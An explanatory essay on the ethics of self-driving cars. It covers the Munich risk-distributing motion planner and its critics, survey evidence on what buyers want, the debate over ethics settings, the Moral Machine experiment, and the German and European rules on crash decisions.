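A car programmed to protect only its passenger would drive close to the cyclist. Minimising total risk would keep it in the middle, and sharing the risk as equally as possible would move it towards the lorry. No single trip involves a dilemma, and almost all end without injury, but over ten million trips the programmer's choice of lane position determines whether the car hits 40 cyclists or 15.

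### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) at the Technical University of Munich put this kind of reasoning into a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023.

The planner repeats four steps throughout the drive. First, it generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk each one imposes on each road user. Second, it sorts the trajectories by validity and rejects any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. This is why the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. Third, it calculates a cost for each of the best available trajectories. Fourth, it carries out the one with the lowest cost.

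Risk is again probability times harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go, and the harm from a formula that the researchers fitted to American crash data, using mass, speed, angle and point of impact. They deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender. Mass matters because the lighter vehicle changes speed more abruptly. In a collision between a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry, the car undergoes about 91% of the combined change in speed.

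Normally, the cost of a trajectory also includes delay and discomfort. If no valid trajectory is left, only risk counts. The risk part combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

The first term is utilitarian. The second adds up the differences in risk between road users. The third is based on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher John Rawls. The last gives less weight, but always some, to risks for people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) determine how much each principle counts.

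In the example of the lorry and the cyclist, average risk favours the middle position (12, against 14 close to the lorry), while equality favours the position close to the lorry (a difference of 4, against 8). With equal weights, the car moves towards the lorry. It stays in the middle only if average risk counts for more than twice as much as equality. The worst harm is 0.8 in every position, so the worst-harm principle doesn't affect where the car drives, though it would favour slowing down. The formula makes the moral choice explicit and easy to inspect, but that choice lies in the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research and public agreement. They used equal weights in their tests only as an example.

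They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. The university's ethics institute, the IEAI, led with this finding in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*. The simulated accidents support it less clearly, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents. They also left the responsibility principle out of the tests, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

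### Whose view of the risk

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection in this debate was that some of the established principles the planner used were out of context and could directly oppose each other. The lorry example supports the second point, since average risk and equality push the car in opposite directions. This conflict doesn't defeat the planner, because the weights are there to settle it, but somebody has to justify the weights.

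Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. This may be safe according to the self-driving car's sensors, but the other driver has had no warning. They also say the planner ignores differences in how severe a collision would be for each side. This second criticism seems unfair, because the Munich formula assigns more harm to the lighter vehicle and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately. But the planner does leave out how well other people can predict what the car will do.

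Their own planner estimates this and minimises the average of the car's risk and the risk as others would see it. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with a version that minimised only the car's risk, the planner increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn, the car-only version went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the new planner stopped and let it pass. A version that minimised only the risk as others would see it did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making the others safer.

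The results suggest that a little self-sacrifice by the car can help others a lot, and that complete self-sacrifice is a bad rule. But the other vehicles followed fixed paths, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those vehicles' drivers were about the car. They also compared their planner with a selfish version of itself, not with the Munich planner, so they haven't shown that it is better than the Munich one.

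*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* moves the principles into training. It uses average risk and equality as penalties while a system learns to drive by trial and error, so the ethics becomes part of the learned behaviour. This may suit situations that no engineer foresaw, but it loses part of what Goodall liked about risk management, because an investigator can read a weight in a cost function but can't easily find it once training has spread it across a neural network.

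### Trappl's forecasts and the record

In 2015, Trappl reported that forecasters expected fully self-driving cars between 2025 and 2030, and that it would be no real surprise if they arrived sooner. He said it was generally agreed that they would drastically reduce road deaths. He himself predicted that there would be many decisions like the bus driver's.

The date has proved fairly accurate. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no driver. Its cars still can't go everywhere, and the company has recalled their software several times to correct how they drive.

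In its published analyses, Waymo has found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That is evidence for the kind of improvement Trappl described, but he was writing about deaths. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can compare its death rate precisely with that of human drivers. Driverless cars also still account for only a tiny share of the miles driven in America each year, so they can't yet have changed the national death toll much.

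An overall crash rate also can't show how a car makes moral choices. In the lorry example, the car has 60 collisions in ten million trips whether it drives close to the cyclist or in the middle, but it hits twice as many cyclists when it drives close to them. A company could greatly reduce injury crashes while shifting some of the remaining risk from its passengers to people outside the car. Separate figures for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers would help detect this, though they wouldn't show whether the car ever had a less harmful option.

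Crash rates also do not show how many crashes have involved a choice like the bus driver's. A car can go wrong when there is no such choice to make, for example by failing to recognise that a road is closed. An ethical substrate with a rule about obeying the police would help only if the rest of the software correctly identified what a police car was doing.

Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that a real self-driving car will not face the dilemma, because its best response will be an emergency stop. Tyres have limited grip, and steering uses up grip that the car needs for braking. This fits Trappl's school bus, which skidded when its driver swerved. If Davnall is right, a car could handle such cases without an explicit ethical system. But the harm from an emergency stop depends on the car's speed and the room it has left, which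 result from the software's earlier decisions about risk.

Google's patents show some of how engineers have thought about such decisions, though a company may never use an invention it patents. To find out how a particular car distributes risk, an investigator would need its planner's records, including the manoeuvres it rejected and the score it gave each one.

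## Who sets the rules: passengers, governments and cultures

A planner's records can show how a car distributes risk, but not who had the right to decide this. Trappl ends his 2015 chapter with two open questions about that decision: whether a car programmed to hit the bigger vehicle would sell, and whether drivers should preset such choices on the dashboard. This ethics setting would let an owner or passenger choose in advance how the car decides in a crash.

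### What buyers want

The best-known evidence on sales comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The three researchers ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants in the United States. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and received 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that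 always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Participants still rated the sacrifice as moral on average.

The fourth survey asked people to divide 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when people considered what they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to ride in a car that protects its own passengers while benefiting from other people's cars that would sacrifice theirs to save more lives.

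None of the surveys asked about Trappl's Mini and SUV, but their results suggest that people might well approve of a car that hits the bigger vehicle and still buy a different one. The SUV is heavier, so hitting it is more dangerous for the car's own passengers than hitting the Mini, and buyers would have to accept a slightly higher risk.

The respondents were answering questions about imaginary cars that they had never been able to buy, and the scenarios left out uncertainty about who would die. Sales may also matter less than Trappl expected. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which looks back on this research, notes that fully autonomous cars are still not for sale, although Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. People who hail a taxi are choosing a ride and may never ask how the car would decide in a crash. The company that owns the fleet sets those rules, and it has its own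 reasons to avoid frightening passengers or killing pedestrians.

### A personal setting or a common one

The main argument for an ethics setting is autonomy. Jason Millar, who also wrote for the 2016 journal issue, compares the choice to one in medical ethics, where doctors may not impose a risky treatment on a patient who refuses it. By the same reasoning, an engineer should not decide for passengers that they will die to save a stranger. This argument has some force in Trappl's cliff case, because the passenger's own life is at stake. It is much weaker when the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, because the passenger would then be deciding what happens to other people. A setting may also shift blame. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of an algorithm would be to blame for the harm it caused.

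*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* takes the names of its two main options, a personal ethics setting and a mandatory one, from Gogoll and Müller, who defend a mandatory setting that minimises expected deaths. They claim that this setting is in passengers' own interest, even though it might sacrifice them, because personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

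In an invented example, a country has a million people, who all spend equal time alone in a self-driving car and on foot. Once a year, one of these cars must kill either its passenger or two pedestrians. A selfish car saves its passenger, and an impartial car kills as few people as possible. The table gives one resident's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, in millionths.

| Resident's own setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
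|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1 | 3 |
| Selfish | 0 | 2 |

Whatever the others choose, the selfish setting lowers the resident's risk by one in a million. But if everyone chooses it, each resident's risk is two in a million, twice what it would be if all the cars were impartial. Gogoll and Müller doubt that manufacturers could solve this by agreeing on a standard, since they are spread around the world and their customers would prefer something else, which leaves governments to set one.

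The argument assumes that people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks is better off if all cars are selfish, while a child who never rides in a car is better off if all are impartial. A government could still defend the mandatory setting to the habitual driver as fair or as saving more lives, but it could not claim that the setting is in the driver's own interest.

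Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that legally requiring self-sacrifice could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. In their fifth survey, average support for such a law stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without the law and 21 with it. In the imaginary country, the rule saves one life a year. If human drivers there kill 100 people a year and self-driving cars would halve that number, delaying the cars by one year would mean 50 more deaths, as many as the rule would prevent in 50 years. The worry is serious because the crashes covered by the rule are so rare compared with ordinary ones. It is much harder to tell from survey answers given in 2015 whether there would be a delay and how long it would last.

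*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both options, on grounds of duty as well as consequences, and concludes that cars should have no ethics settings. This would spare passengers the choice, but programmers would still have to decide whether the car brakes or swerves.

### What happens to the passenger's responsibility

The person in a self-driving car no longer drives it, whoever chooses the rule it follows. Coeckelbergh (2016), in *Responsibility and the Moral Phenomenology of Using Self-Driving Cars*, looks at how this affects the passenger. He starts with Aristotle's two conditions for responsibility, that people control what they do and know what they are doing. He adds a third condition, that they must also be responsible to someone, which requires them to perceive the other person as a person. A driver who mistakes someone lying on a dark, foggy road for debris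 cannot act responsibly towards them.

A passenger in a self-driving car meets none of the three conditions. The car has control, and the passenger may not be watching the road, and so is hardly aware of other people on it. Coeckelbergh does not think the car can take over the responsibility, because it lacks consciousness and cannot recognise anyone as a person. Partial automation may not help much, since people who drive only occasionally lose skill and attention. He admits that ordinary cars already cause some of this problem, because their metal and glass hide drivers from one another.

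An ethics setting would give passengers a little control, but not the knowledge or the relation to others that a driver has. Someone who selects "hit the larger vehicle" in a car park doesn't know who will be in that vehicle, or when a crash might happen. Passengers could still be responsible for choosing a setting, much as voters are for supporting a law, but this differs from a driver's responsibility to a cyclist they can see.

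Coeckelbergh describes how using the car feels but offers no measurements. He also doesn't show that the roads would be more dangerous, since an inattentive passenger in a good self-driving car may harm fewer people than an attentive driver. He ends by suggesting that people in different cultures may experience automation differently and have different ideas of responsibility.

### Whether ethicists agree, and whether countries do

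Trappl's chapter does not discuss culture. In his manual, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose software learns a principle from cases that ethicists have already settled, come closest to addressing it. They consider the objection that no action is ethically correct because all value judgements are relative to a society or an individual. They reply that ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do in many particular cases. They say ethics looks more divided than it is because hard cases get more attention, much as disasters get more attention than good news.

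The reply is useful to an engineer, who needs agreed answers more than a theory of why they are right. It doesn't refute relativism, because societies with different values can still agree on many cases. The Andersons also write about agreement among ethicists rather than societies. They test a learned principle by comparing the machine's answers with an ethicist's. If the ethicists who supply and check the cases share a background, the test won't show which answers people elsewhere would reject.

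In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose between two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each session had 13 accidents, which differed in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

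The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Nearly half a million visitors also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. These traits somewhat affected how strong the preferences were, but did not reverse any of them.

Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains mostly Latin American countries and countries with French influence.

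*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four of the 117 countries ranked on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
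| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The scale exaggerates the differences. Japan scores zero because no other country on the list had a weaker preference for saving more people, not because Japanese visitors were indifferent to numbers. Similarly, Edmond Awad says in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' interview *The morality of the machine* (2024) that people in East Asia and the Middle East also spared the young more often than the old, but by a smaller margin. He adds that visitors from countries with a strong rule of law, such as Germany and Japan, were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers, while those from countries where it was weaker saw this as an outrageously harsh punishment for crossing the road.

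The Andersons' optimism, then, holds up fairly well for the direction of the main preferences, even among the general public. People differ mostly in how strongly they hold these preferences, but that matters to a programmer who has to set weights, for example when saving two old people means killing one child.

### What the Moral Machine cannot settle

These figures describe the choices of people who found a website and wanted to play. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that too few people from African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge. Even a better sample would only show what people prefer, and a car that spared executives over homeless people would be unjust even if most people in a country favoured it. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, though they warn of a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children. Hölzer reports that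 Bonnefon, who also worked on the Moral Machine, said the team included social status to highlight the limits of using such experiments to guide policy.

The website also forced people to choose one side. In a much smaller study of fewer than 1,000 people, the psychologists Bigman and Gray added an option to treat both sides equally. The share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. So even the preference for the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine, may partly result from the forced choice.

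Researchers disagree about whether the preference for saving more people survives the same test. In a 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and thinks the book swapped the two figures. If he is right, the study undermines what Paulo and Kirchmair suggest may be their most important finding, that most people think it right to protect the larger group.

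Hölzer also objects that current cars cannot reliably detect age, sex or status, and sometimes miscount people. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.

Researchers continue to use the data. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* adapts the car dilemmas into serious but non-fatal ones for robots run by language models and uses the national scores as a reference. This assumes that a country's answers about fatal crashes carry over to a robot's everyday choices. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes an experiment on choosing a common policy, in which each country is a voter with 24 moral weights estimated from the answers of its Moral Machine visitors. Voting is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but these votes are based on answers from volunteers who had no option to treat people equally. A country's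 single vote may also represent very many people or very few, since the largest national sample in the Moral Machine had 448,125 people and the smallest in the cluster analysis had 101.

A government can still consider public opinion without being bound by it. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a hybrid method, favoured by some researchers, that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. Paulo and Kirchmair propose a version in which human rights settle cases where moral theories and public preferences give no clear answer. For example, the right to equality counts against favouring the young.

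### The German rules

Germany relied mainly on experts. Its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers and others, which published its rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, which would settle the case of the school bus and the deer. Under Rule 8, a genuine choice between one human life and another cannot be standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

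Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission could not agree on how to explain this. One argument was that if a program lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who the victims will be, it is in the interest even of those it later harms. This resembles Gogoll and Müller's reasoning. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also held that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

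Visitors to the Moral Machine agreed with rule 7 but disagreed with rule 9 about age. That disagreement looks smaller given Bigman and Gray's study, in which most people chose to treat all ages equally when they had that option.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, must give human life the highest priority, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on setting victims off against one another, but it also did not require cars to save the larger number. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity already forbids such trade-offs.

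A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' safety above that of people outside it. People call this the "Mercedes rule", because a representative of the company had said its cars would put occupants first. European Union rules from the same year contain similar bans on using personal characteristics and on favouring occupants, and also require manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. As of 2023, neither federal nor state law in the United States had addressed such dilemmas.

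These rules settle much of Trappl's dashboard question for Europe. A manufacturer could not lawfully offer a setting that prioritises the passenger or young people. A setting that lets the passenger choose between hitting the Mini and the SUV is less clearly illegal, since a vehicle's size is not a personal characteristic, but the duty to reduce harm leaves passengers little choice.

The rules do not settle the helmet case. The commission's examples of personal features are all traits of the person, and a helmet is equipment, so a car could perhaps take it into account. The duty to reduce harm would then favour hitting the rider who wears one, and so would the European rule about vulnerability. But rule 8 does not allow a standard answer to a choice between two lives, and a court might well decide that a helmet is tied closely enough to its wearer to count as a personal feature. German law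 also requires motorcyclists to wear helmets, so the car would spare the rider who broke the law by hitting the one who obeyed it. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1% preferred to spare people who followed the rules even when equal treatment was an option.

A United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which need a person ready to take over, comes closer to an answer. Hölzer explains that it allows a car to swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking and does not cause a collision with another road user in its path. Swerving into either motorcyclist would break that condition, so the car would have to brake. Hölzer wants braking to be the default for driverless cars as well, because the software can rarely predict what a swerve will lead to. The car might then hit whatever was in front of it, and its own passenger might be hurt, but its decision would not depend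 on who was wearing a helmet.
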